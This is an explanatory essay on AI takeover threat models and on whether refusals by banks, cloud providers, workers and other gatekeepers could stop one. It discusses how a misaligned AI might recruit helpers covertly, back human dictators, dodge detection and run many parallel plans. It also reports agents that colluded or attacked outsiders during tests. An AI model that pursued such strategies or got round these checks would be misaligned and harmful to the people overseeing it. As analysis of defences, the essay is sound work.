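# Human help as a limit on AI takeover, and what institutions can refuse to supply

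## What a takeover would need from people

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, whether by force, by stealth or gradually. Researchers study the possibility through arguments, experiments on existing systems, and scenarios, which are stories that follow an imagined AI from its training to its takeover. The AI in these stories is usually misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It is also an AI agent, meaning that it takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages, spending money or running software.

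*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that writers on "loss of control" typically have a takeover by capable, misaligned systems in mind, but often leave control itself undefined. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Takeover is narrower because some AI system has to end up in charge, but it need not be violent. Chin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bales, who counts it as disempowerment if AI systems come to play the key role in determining humanity's future, even if they never dominate anyone. That could happen through gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as institutions hand more of their work to AI.

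People matter to an AI takeover because an AI is software running on machines that somebody owns, in buildings that somebody can enter. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) addressed this weakness. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI systems of roughly human ability would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asked whether they could win. If training such a system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second, the operations used in training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or some 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies of it for a year, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

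Even with that many workers, people could still attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario therefore need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they can run servers and factories without interference, and they recruit people to get one.

### The five inputs

What the AI needs from people in these stories comes down to five things.

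- Money pays for most of the rest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell the story of an escaped AI named Sable. Copies of it earn wages by posing as remote freelancers, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book.
- Computing power is what an AI thinks with and copies itself onto. Karnofsky notes that a customer of Amazon's cloud service generally does not have to appear in person to rent server time.
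- Hardware covers chips, robots, factory machinery and weapons. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), new factories turn out a million robots a month by the end of 2028.
- Legal standing is the capacity to own property, sign contracts, hold licences and receive official permission. Karnofsky's headquarters would on paper belong to a human ally, and he thinks this could make it very hard for the authorities to detect.
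- Physical labour is anything that takes a body. The website RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands. The Decoder, in *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, found one AI offering $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. The founder said the site had 10,000 users within 48 hours.

An AI could also take some of these without anybody's help. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours cites hackers who stole $624 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin Network and went unnoticed for six days. An AI could steal money and computing power over a network, but not a licensed engineer's signature or a day's labour, at least until there are enough robots to hijack. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours article made a related objection to takeover stories in general, which is that an AI needs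 electricity to live and people do not, and that nearly all existing military equipment has some manual components, though the commenter allowed that this may change.

### Five stories compared

*AI 2027* has the most detail on help that people give openly. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its AI is working against it, but a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Its successor, Agent-5, advises senior officials, who come to rely on it. To win an arms race with China, the US government then creates special economic zones where it waives the usual regulations. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to work in the zones for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its factories. Nobody hides from these workers that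 their manager is an AI, but they do not know its goals.

In Sable's story most of the help is covert. After stealing a copy of itself, Sable befriends lonely people, runs social media accounts through human proxies, bribes researchers, and keeps robots in a remote barn with the help of a go-between. Later it causes a pandemic, but it still needs workers to maintain data centres, so it wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save.

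80,000 Hours offers two shorter stories. In one, which it credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, governments and companies hand decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins, such as fewer complaints about the police, for what people care about. In the other, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a careful research team tests a single, extremely capable AI, finds nothing wrong and connects it to the internet.

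| Story | What people do | Do they know whom they help? | When does the AI stop needing them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's AI headquarters | Rent servers, acquire property, build robots | Some are allies who know; others have no idea | No date; the headquarters must first have the means to attack |
| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Officials authorise, investors pay, workers build factories | They know it is an AI and misjudge its aims | Late 2029, apart from a few niche industries |
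| Sable, as SuperSummary retells it | Employ it, front for it, take its bribes; after the pandemic, keep infrastructure running | Employers do not; how much the bribed researchers know is left open | Bit by bit as androids replace the dead, then entirely once Sable becomes superintelligent, about three years after its creation |
| 80,000 Hours, many systems with measurable goals | Put AI in charge of policy and law enforcement | They know it is AI and lose track of what it is pursuing | No date; the AIs might still hire or coerce people for the final attack |
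| 80,000 Hours, one very capable system | Connect it to the internet and adopt it worldwide | They know it is an AI that might seek power; good test results reassure them | Some time before the final weapon, for which the story names no human maker |

In *AI 2027*, the AI depends on human work for about two years during which the workers have almost no leverage. Leverage here means the ability to change another party's behaviour by withholding something it needs or otherwise making it worse off. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. At that point the AI, Agent-5, still avoids an open coup because people could probably shut it down. Yet most of the factory building happens in 2028, and people do not become obsolete until late 2029. The workers could in principle all walk out, but they have no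 reason to, because the pay is excellent and the AI appears to be on their side.

Stories like this come from people who already worry about takeover, and none of them is evidence that an AI would behave as described. *AI 2027* is a considered guess, based on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues also compare predicting their AI's actions to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details of Sable's plan as illustration and only its ending as a prediction.

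Scenarios may also overstate how much a takeover would need people. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they deliberately chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. They find it entirely plausible that Sable would have become superintelligent straight away, in which case the story would have skipped the chapter with the freelancing, the bribes and the go-betweens. They kept that chapter because a faster story would have felt less believable. Human helpers may therefore appear in nearly every detailed scenario partly because readers find such stories easier to believe.

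The opposite complaint is that the stories make help too easy to get. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) objects that the rest of the world stays passive while Sable acts. In the story, there are no meaningful AI regulations, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Kraus finds this unrealistic even for the present, let alone for a society that has lived with AI systems nearly as capable as Sable.

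### Getting help and denying it

A person who knowingly helps an AI is aware of whom and what they are helping, while an unwitting helper does not know who is behind the request, what it is for, or both. By this definition, the factory workers in *AI 2027* are unwitting, even though they take their orders from an AI.

An AI can get help by payment, deception, persuasion or coercion. 80,000 Hours gives much the same list, but separately includes promises of future wealth, power or happiness, which fall somewhere between payment and persuasion. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the AIs honestly tell someone that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. Persuasion can also be ordinary. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose not to make Agent-5, the AI in their scenario, able to talk anyone into anything, and they say their plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better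 at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

The four methods carry different risks for the AI. A deceived helper may stop on learning the truth. A blackmailed helper has a motive to go to the police, though they may be afraid to. A persuaded helper is probably the most dangerous, since they will lie to others for the AI and let it use their real name. A paid helper may know all, some or none of the plan, and someone doing a small job for an ordinary fee has little reason to wonder about the client.

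A gatekeeper is a person or organisation, such as a bank, a cloud provider or a licensed engineer, whose consent is needed for a particular input. Gatekeepers and ordinary workers can withhold help in three ways.

A rule may forbid the transaction or attach conditions to it. The most important example is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which requires a seller to establish who a buyer is and sometimes what the purchase is for. Banks are the familiar case. Rules are useful because the clerk who applies them does not need to suspect anything, but they cover only what their drafters thought of. A KYC check might catch an AI posing as a customer, but Karnofsky's human ally would pass it with a genuine passport.

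A professional norm is looser and applies more widely. Members of a profession share a sense of what they won't do, no matter who asks, and they support colleagues who refuse. *Liberty by Design*, an essay on automation and political power, argues that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order, and that this limits what a commander can use troops for. It makes a similar point about companies and governments, which fail if their staff choose to leave.

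Another kind is personal refusal, where someone says no for their own reasons, without a rule or profession to back them. Anyone can do it, including a person reading an odd errand on RentAHuman. But it is also the easiest kind to wear down, because the person refusing faces the consequences alone and may never find out whether it mattered.

### When a refusal stops something

A refusal can stop a takeover only if the helper recognises that the request would aid one, is willing to refuse, and cannot be replaced.

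Recognition fails most often in the covert stories. Karnofsky imagines an AI whose human allies run a huge number of copies for it, and remarks that from outside this might look like people renting servers to trade on financial markets. Kraus is probably right that a society with such AIs would be more suspicious than the one in Sable's story, but a cloud provider could not use general suspicion to identify which of its thousands of customers was helping an AI. If it turned away everyone who resembled Karnofsky's traders, it would lose a good deal of honest business.

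In *AI 2027*, the people who could stop the AI are unwilling to. The company's own researchers recognise the danger and brief the committee on it, but others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. According to the scenario's official summary, the people deciding also stand to lose a lot of power by slowing down. Two votes the other way would have stopped the AI's internal use. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar failure in their book's story about a company called Galvanic and its AI, Sable. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they write that a company with enough fear of its own AI, which Galvanic lacks, would see the warning signs and shut Sable down immediately.

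The third condition concerns substitute suppliers, meaning other people or firms able to provide what the first one refused. Sable does not rely on one laboratory, but bribes researchers in some places, funds questionable labs abroad and promotes laboratory automation, all in parallel. If ten firms could each fill an order, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, an AI that asked all ten would still have about a 65% chance of getting what it wanted. That chance can be much lower or higher if the firms' decisions are linked. A shared rule or blacklist may make all ten refuse together, while a disguise that fools one firm may well fool the others.

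### Four views of the dependence

Writers who agree that an AI would need people at first hold roughly four positions on whether that need gives people any protection.

The first view is that people can withhold the help. Kraus argues that more cautious developers and better-secured laboratories could make a takeover harder at the obstacles Sable gets past. The second is that the AI will get the help anyway, because an escaped system would have so many options that closing some would leave plenty of others. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote Sable's story to convey this. The third is that the help will soon be unnecessary because AI will be self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as AI joined to enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing without human labour. The fourth is that people will lawfully provide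 the help before anyone thinks to refuse, much as in *AI 2027*, where spreading the AI ever more widely was "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

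## The case that institutions can withhold the help

The idea that people can defeat a ruler by refusing to help is much older than AI. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, gave it its best-known modern form in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers have very little power of their own. They depend on officials who carry out orders, workers who keep the economy going, and soldiers and police who punish the disobedient, and they lose power if enough of these people stop cooperating. Sharp listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, material resources, sanctions, and intangible factors such as habits of obedience. People obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, and any of these can change.

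An AI would start out needing more help than a dictator does. It has no body or legal standing, and of Sharp's six sources of power it brings only skills and knowledge. A strike by experts would therefore hurt it less than it would hurt a human ruler, but it would still need people to do physical work and to let it use their property and names. It would also start without police to punish those who refuse, so refusing early would be fairly safe.

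Sharp's theory fits less well when the AI is hidden. The subjects in his theory know who rules them, but people cannot withdraw consent from an AI they don't know they are helping. A hidden AI would rely on the ordinary habit of serving any customer who pays. To stop it, institutions would have to refuse improper requests no matter who made them.

### Keeping capable AI from gaining power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain how such institutions could work. They separate an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. The usual fear is that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that powerful systems will then escape human control. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to think nobody can prevent this gain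 in power, so they work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep increasing, but they think people can stop capable systems from becoming powerful.

They doubt that alignment can provide most of the protection, because an AI model often lacks the context to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The better defences are downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would put the defences where people buy and screen materials.

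Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to work against misaligned AI. A company's rule that two people must approve a large payment applies whether a thief, a careless employee or an AI has asked for the money. Financial controls and safety regulations already provide many such defences. They add methods from engineering, such as giving each system only the access its task requires and using circuit breakers that halt operations when something crosses a safety threshold.

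Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend trust in stages. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. This works against a clumsy AI, but one that behaved well until it had enough power would pass every stage. They treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can inspect the internals of the system they are testing.

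*AI as Normal Technology* has two gaps that matter for takeover. It excludes military AI, but in *AI 2027* Agent-5 gets its factories through an arms race. It also predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Even if that is right, a well-paid helper may see no conflict between the work and their own interests.

### Resilience

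Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm, following the scholars Marchant and Stevens. Their examples include early warning systems, duties to report accidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. If most of the economy relies on a handful of models, they argue, a flaw in one model endangers everyone who uses that model, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Banks would face the same risk if they all screened their customers with one AI.

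Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They consider AI transformative, and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If such models are widely available, one developer's success at alignment would not protect people from someone else's misaligned system.

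Resilience also appeals to some people who reject the rest of the outlook. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online critique, says the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs is deeply wrong, but that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be correct, precisely because AI is not normal and defences must keep up with it.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat today's professions and regulations as fixed, and they would like, for instance, to find faster ways to test new drugs. So they would remove some of the friction that slows AI down while relying on the rest for safety. That could be sensible, but a reformer looking at a slow approval process may not be able to tell whether safety depends on the delay.

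### People adapt, and software waits for a patch

Another argument for optimism is that society fights back. The blog post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a version of this argument in which a friend of the author compares politics to an efficient market. Many people want power and guard what they have, so there should be few easy ways left to seize it, and when somebody finds a new one, the others notice and respond. An attacker who finds a flaw in an operating system, by contrast, can use it on every machine running the same version until somebody writes a patch and the owners install it. People differ from one another, and they talk. After a few have lost money to a new telephone scam, their neighbours start hanging up.

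Institutions can learn in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Afterwards the authorities introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers. An AI that needed thousands of helpers over several years would give people many chances to learn.

But learning requires somebody to notice the first attempt and tell others, and enough time to react before the next one. It doesn't help against a first attempt that succeeds. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also questions whether power is so well guarded. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also keep trying through years of failure. It could support many ambitious people and put more effort into those who made progress.

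The record with chatbots is not very encouraging either. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI psychosis", the delusions some people develop while talking to chatbots, surprised most observers. In July 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of these delusions, and why nobody had built one beforehand.

### Why several weak checks can add up

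A plan that needs many kinds of help has to get past many gatekeepers, and it may fail even if none of them is very good at spotting problems. Suppose there are ten, including a bank, a cloud provider, a landlord and a licensing office, and each independently has a 20% chance of noticing that something is wrong. If a single detection ends the plan, its chance of getting past all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

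That result assumes that gatekeepers raise the alarm. Suppose instead that each one still spots and refuses 20% of requests but tells no one, and that the AI can try three suppliers at each of the ten stages. All three refuse only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3), so the plan gets through all ten stages about 92% of the time. This is a good reason to care about the reporting duties and whistleblower protections on Narayanan and Kapoor's list.

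The 11% figure also depends on the gatekeepers making their mistakes independently. If one disguise fools either all ten or none of them, the AI's chance of success rises to 80%, even with the alarm. If the AI ran ten plans at once through people with no connection to one another, and an alarm about one plan did not expose the others, it would have about a 68% chance that at least one worked. The calculation also assumes that the AI needs all ten gatekeepers and does not steal the money or the computing power instead. How often real checks catch anything is a separate empirical question.

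### When defenders have AI too

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that takeover stories give AI to only one side. He accepts the AI 2027 scenario's fast timeline for the sake of argument. He objects that its leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the scenario's world can cure cancer by 2029.

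In the scenario's "race" ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills most of humanity in 2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin thinks better defences would make such a clean victory unlikely. He roughly guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune systems by one and a half. These multiply to 18, within his range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles. A measles patient infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would be roughly enough, but a tenfold one would not.

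The defences don't have to be perfect. An AI that already held a strong position would have a lot to lose from an attack that only half worked, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it. If so, it would need people for longer, which would give them more time to notice something wrong and refuse to help.

Buterin names three preconditions for this. First, local authorities must run physical security, and the same AI must not control all of them. Second, that AI must be unable to break into everyone's defences at once. Third, it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. The first and third are close to Sharp's theory, since they require police who don't answer to the AI and a public still willing to resist.

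On the second, Buterin reverses the usual view that people are adaptable and software is fragile. He expects software to become very hard to attack in the long run, because developers with good bug-finding AI will fix flaws before release, though he admits this is more optimistic than the mainstream view. To protect people from manipulation, he proposes giving them AI systems that run on their own devices and act in their interests. If time is short, he would start with politicians, civil servants and key company staff, since their decisions matter most.

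### Against a far more capable AI

One objection is that none of this would stop an AI far more capable than its opponents. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that in the "race" ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal. The researcher Abram Demski adds that the defensive technology would itself come from AI, and that the best AIs would all belong to one coalition, so they could simply not produce whatever would stop them. Kokotajlo thinks they could do this without arousing much suspicion, by conspicuously funding many defence projects but leaving out the ones that would work.

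Another researcher, Tom Davidson, suggested a test for this. A company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences, ask its AI for the same, and look for good ideas the AI had left out. Davidson thought a company was unlikely to go to the trouble. The test would also miss any defence the experts had not thought of.

Much depends on how far ahead the leading AI is. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would be too much. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the front and at least one of them had an aligned AI, but he expects aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson replied that six months might not matter much, since a takeover would take years and so would building physical defences against it. Rival AIs would not help if they were all misaligned. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that they might join forces against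 humanity and share the gains.

Buterin largely concedes the point about leads. He writes that defence is unrealistic exactly when one actor gets very far ahead, which is why he wants capable AI spread widely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained how a small lead could become a large one. The ratios between AIs stay the same if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but the leader pulls away if growth is faster than exponential. For example, if each AI's growth rate is proportional to its capability, an AI that starts 10% ahead will be 11 times as capable as its rival by the time the rival has grown tenfold. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap by whoever first makes some breakthrough.

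In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone builds and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade. The essay defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon, and think people will outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team agree that controls other than alignment can help to manage weaker systems, but expect them to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman. At the time, the team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). Both sides therefore think institutions can restrain weaker AI, but they disagree by decades about how long that will be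 enough.

Institutions have to use the control they have, even against weaker AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, because organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team, objects that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it.

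In their joint essay, the two teams agreed that current AIs should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decision-making. A year later, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing* that AI was becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people could guard against the risks. AI can be integral without being autonomous, but an operator that cannot run its network without AI will find it hard to switch the AI off, even with good grounds for suspicion.

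## The case that an AI would get the help anyway

Refusals matter less if an AI can keep asking. Even if a bank, a cloud provider and a thousand strangers all turned it down, somebody else might agree. People who hold this view think that somebody almost certainly would, and that one or two helpers might be enough.

The best-known example, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), needs only one human helper. An AI orders biological material online from a commercial supplier, then bribes or persuades a stranger, who doesn't know the client is an AI, to do a short piece of laboratory work with the material. The work produces a tiny, simple machine that helps build better ones, and soon the AI no longer needs people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (c. 2014), which asked for such stories, includes an earlier version in which the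 AI may pay, blackmail or fool its one helper.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's example involves an extremely capable AI, but the general argument doesn't have to. Its strongest form runs roughly as follows:

1. A takeover plan needs only a few human helpers at first.
2. An AI with internet access can reach billions of people.
3. It can make a very large number of attempts at low cost.
4. Most of what it asks for is ordinary work, which tells the helper nothing about its purpose.
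5. Therefore some people will help.

All four premises are empirical. The evidence is good on reach and cost and mixed on ordinary work. There is almost no evidence on how few helpers a plan would need, because that number depends on technology nobody has built.

Suppose only one person in 10,000 would agree to do a particular job for an AI. If the AI asked 50,000 people and each decided independently, it would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one helper, even though 99.99% of people would refuse. The AI wouldn't have to be very persuasive, because if it were half as convincing, it could get about the same chance by asking twice as many people.

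But the conclusion also needs a premise that the list leaves out, which is that the AI can go on asking until somebody agrees.

### How few helpers would do

A listener to the podcast Bankless thought Yudkowsky's case had a huge hole, since even the AI in his doomsday scenario needed people to act in the physical world. In *Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he answered that many people would be cheerful to help, and joked that Microsoft's Bing chatbot already had supporters. He added that people are very slow, so the AI would use them only to get fast and reliable machinery of its own, and the rest of the world need not hear about it. When one of the hosts asked whether this depended on advances in robotics, Yudkowsky said it depended only on the AI being clever enough to invent what it needed.

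So the claim that a few helpers would be enough rests largely on how inventive the AI is. A commenter on the 2014 appeal complained that takeover stories give the AI a future technology and then credit the AI with everything the technology can do. In the commenter's parody, set in 1920, an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, outcompetes everyone who uses a slide rule, and takes over the world by handling the finances of all the big companies. Spreadsheets later did that work without anyone using them to take over the world.

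Yudkowsky has a partial answer. One step in his example requires the AI to predict the shapes of proteins. Critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could do this, and he says he hears the question less often since the AI system AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2's success is a good reason not to call the other steps impossible. But its developers published its code and predictions, so the ability spread to anyone who wanted it. Yudkowsky's AI would need to invent something important and keep it secret.

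A less inventive AI would need many more people. The one in *AI 2027* needs a construction workforce and gets one because the government supports it. An AI without that support would have to recruit for every job, over a longer period.

### Reach and cheap attempts

Few dispute that an AI could reach enough people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

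The argument that attempts to get human help would take an AI little effort starts from Karnofsky's scenario of several hundred million AI copies. He compares them to a population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as large as humanity, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about those people should also worry about the AIs.

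Karnofsky's number was for a hypothetical future system, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has since made estimates from real hardware. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, roughly calculated a figure of about 7 million digital workers, counting only the limited range of tasks AI could do then. A year later, a report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimated that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. Another report there found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a conversation that costs a dollar today would cost less than a cent in two years.

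These totals overstate what a misaligned AI could use, because many different companies own the chips and customers are paying to use them. But recruiting people would take only a small share of this capacity. A thousandth of Epoch AI's lower figure is 33,000 agents, and if each wrote to ten new people a day, they would contact about 120 million people in a year.

Karnofsky also assumes that the copies would work together, and there is now some evidence that they can. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Later, 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

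### Work that gives nothing away

Most people who rent out a warehouse or run an errand never learn what the warehouse or errand was for, and many employers have never met their remote staff. One commenter on the 2014 appeal imagined an AI working through people by funding their existing projects, while they thought they had found a generous investor.

Other commenters argued over an AI that secretly ran a company like Google. A sceptic said that even a chief executive has to stay within the role, so an AI in that job could negotiate a merger but couldn't hire scientists and tell them to make nerve gas. Somebody answered that it could buy up robot manufacturers without giving a reason, and that outsiders would think of plausible ones themselves, judging by press coverage of Google's investments.

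Staff and suppliers notice a request that doesn't fit the client, but they approve one that does, whatever its purpose. The premise that an AI could get help through ordinary work is therefore strong for money, servers, buildings and errands. It is weaker for dangerous materials and licensed work, where the request itself is a reason to ask questions. Yudkowsky's example has this weakness, because although the stranger in the laboratory may suspect nothing, the supplier of the biological material could check both the customer and the order.

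Each helper's part of the work can also look ordinary even when the whole would look strange. A landlord knows only about the lease and a manufacturer only about the robots, but a bank or an auditor may see the payments for both.

### Backing human rulers

Another argument that an AI would get help comes from history. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had only human abilities, yet gained enormous power over whole nations through their followers. An AI could do the same by backing many ambitious people at once. The author expects an AI to find quicker routes to power, but thinks this one must be possible because people have done it.

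The human-proxy argument allows that an AI might need many helpers. The AI could act through a dictator who commands millions of people. They would know they were obeying him, but need never learn that an AI was behind him. Only the dictator, and perhaps a few others, would have to deal with the AI.

One reply is that these rulers never fully took over, because other people and the economy they depended on still limited them. The post answers that 20th-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever their armies needed, including, in Stalin's case, the atomic bomb. That much power would be enough for an AI that planned to replace people later. The post adds that AI surveillance would help a future dictator control subordinates.

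This argument is convincing about how much power a dictator can have, but it doesn't show that the AI would control the dictator. Someone who has spent years removing rivals might well turn on an adviser that knows all their secrets. The AI would have some protection if the dictator relied on it for surveillance, but it would still have to manage a suspicious and powerful person.

Another reply is that most people who try to seize a country fail, and the dictators who succeeded were lucky. The author accepts that most fail but denies that the successes were pure luck. Much of Leninism is advice on destabilising a stable society, and AI may itself cause crises, for example through unemployment. Lenin and Hitler also wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Conscious ambition on that scale is rare in the population but common among dictators, and the author takes this as evidence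 that they succeeded partly because of what they did.

That last inference is limited because it draws only on dictators who succeeded. Their ambition shows that trying helps, but not how often it works. If each proxy had a one in 10,000 chance of taking over a country, an AI that backed 1,000 of them would have roughly a 10% chance of seeing at least one succeed. Choosing its candidates well and shifting its support to the promising ones would improve those odds. But failed coups lead to arrests and investigations, which might reveal that the AI had been advising the plotters.

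A commenter on the post raised a different doubt, that AI may become superhuman at persuasion much later than at mathematics and programming. People evolved to persuade one another, since their survival and reproduction partly depended on it, but they did not evolve to do mathematics. Checking a proof is also quicker than finding out whether a person has really changed their mind. The commenter was unsure, because language models could already write good legal arguments.

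Recent experiments make this doubt look weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reported that talking to an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But joining a coup is a much bigger step than signing a petition. Another commenter observed that the cult leader Charles Manson kept his followers through drugs and power games, and that the same words may work differently when people think an AI is speaking.

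An AI might not need Manson's skills if it could bring the right people together. One commenter described a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, to which several talented people become attached. They wouldn't normally cooperate, but they can work as a team because they all trust the AI. The commenter admitted that the engineers and security experts such a team would need seem surprisingly resistant to growing attached to chatbots.

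One commenter thought AI might spread power more evenly, because more people would compete for power if everyone became more persuasive. That would require the best AI to be widely available, and another commenter suggested a small group might keep it for themselves.

### More attempts, more chances to be noticed

The argument's weakest step is its assumption that the AI can keep asking people for help. Anyone it approaches might report it instead. If each person were as likely to raise an alarm that stopped the AI as to help it, the AI would have at most an even chance of finding a helper first, however many people it asked.

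Yudkowsky makes a related point in *AGI Ruin* about developers who want to stop others from building a dangerous AI by training their own to do something drastic, such as destroying the world's advanced chips. He writes that they couldn't learn by failing a thousand times, because people would notice. An AI that kept failing at something equally dramatic would have the same problem.

A strange job offer is much less conspicuous. Most people would delete it, as they do fraudulent emails, and anyone who reported it might reach an official who had no reason to connect it with other reports. The argument fails only if people report what they see and somebody connects the reports and can act on them.

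In several incidents in 2026, AI agents were caught after they had contacted or attacked outsiders. In July, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing for hacking ability acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two test challenges, according to its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). As far as the institute knows, none succeeded. It worked with GitHub, the software platform involved, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had dealt with. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a report on three similar events in October, when agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff but didn't reach any private data.

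These cases are encouraging, but they probably make detection look easier than it would be. The agents were being tested, so someone was responsible for them and could examine what they had done. An escaped AI would have no such supervisor. Any attempts that nobody noticed are also missing from the record, and METR investigated the Hugging Face attack only after it had happened.

A cautious AI might make far fewer attempts. One commenter on the 2014 appeal argued that an AI that expected people to destroy it if they discovered it would prefer a slow, low-risk plan and would try to become invaluable before anyone learned what it was. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, too, the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. A few cause trouble, but people keep using AI anyway.

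This sort of caution weakens the argument, which depends on the AI asking so many people that somebody is bound to agree. An AI would find it hard to ask 50,000 strangers and stay hidden. If it approaches only a handful of people instead, it has to choose them well, and each refusal sets it back.

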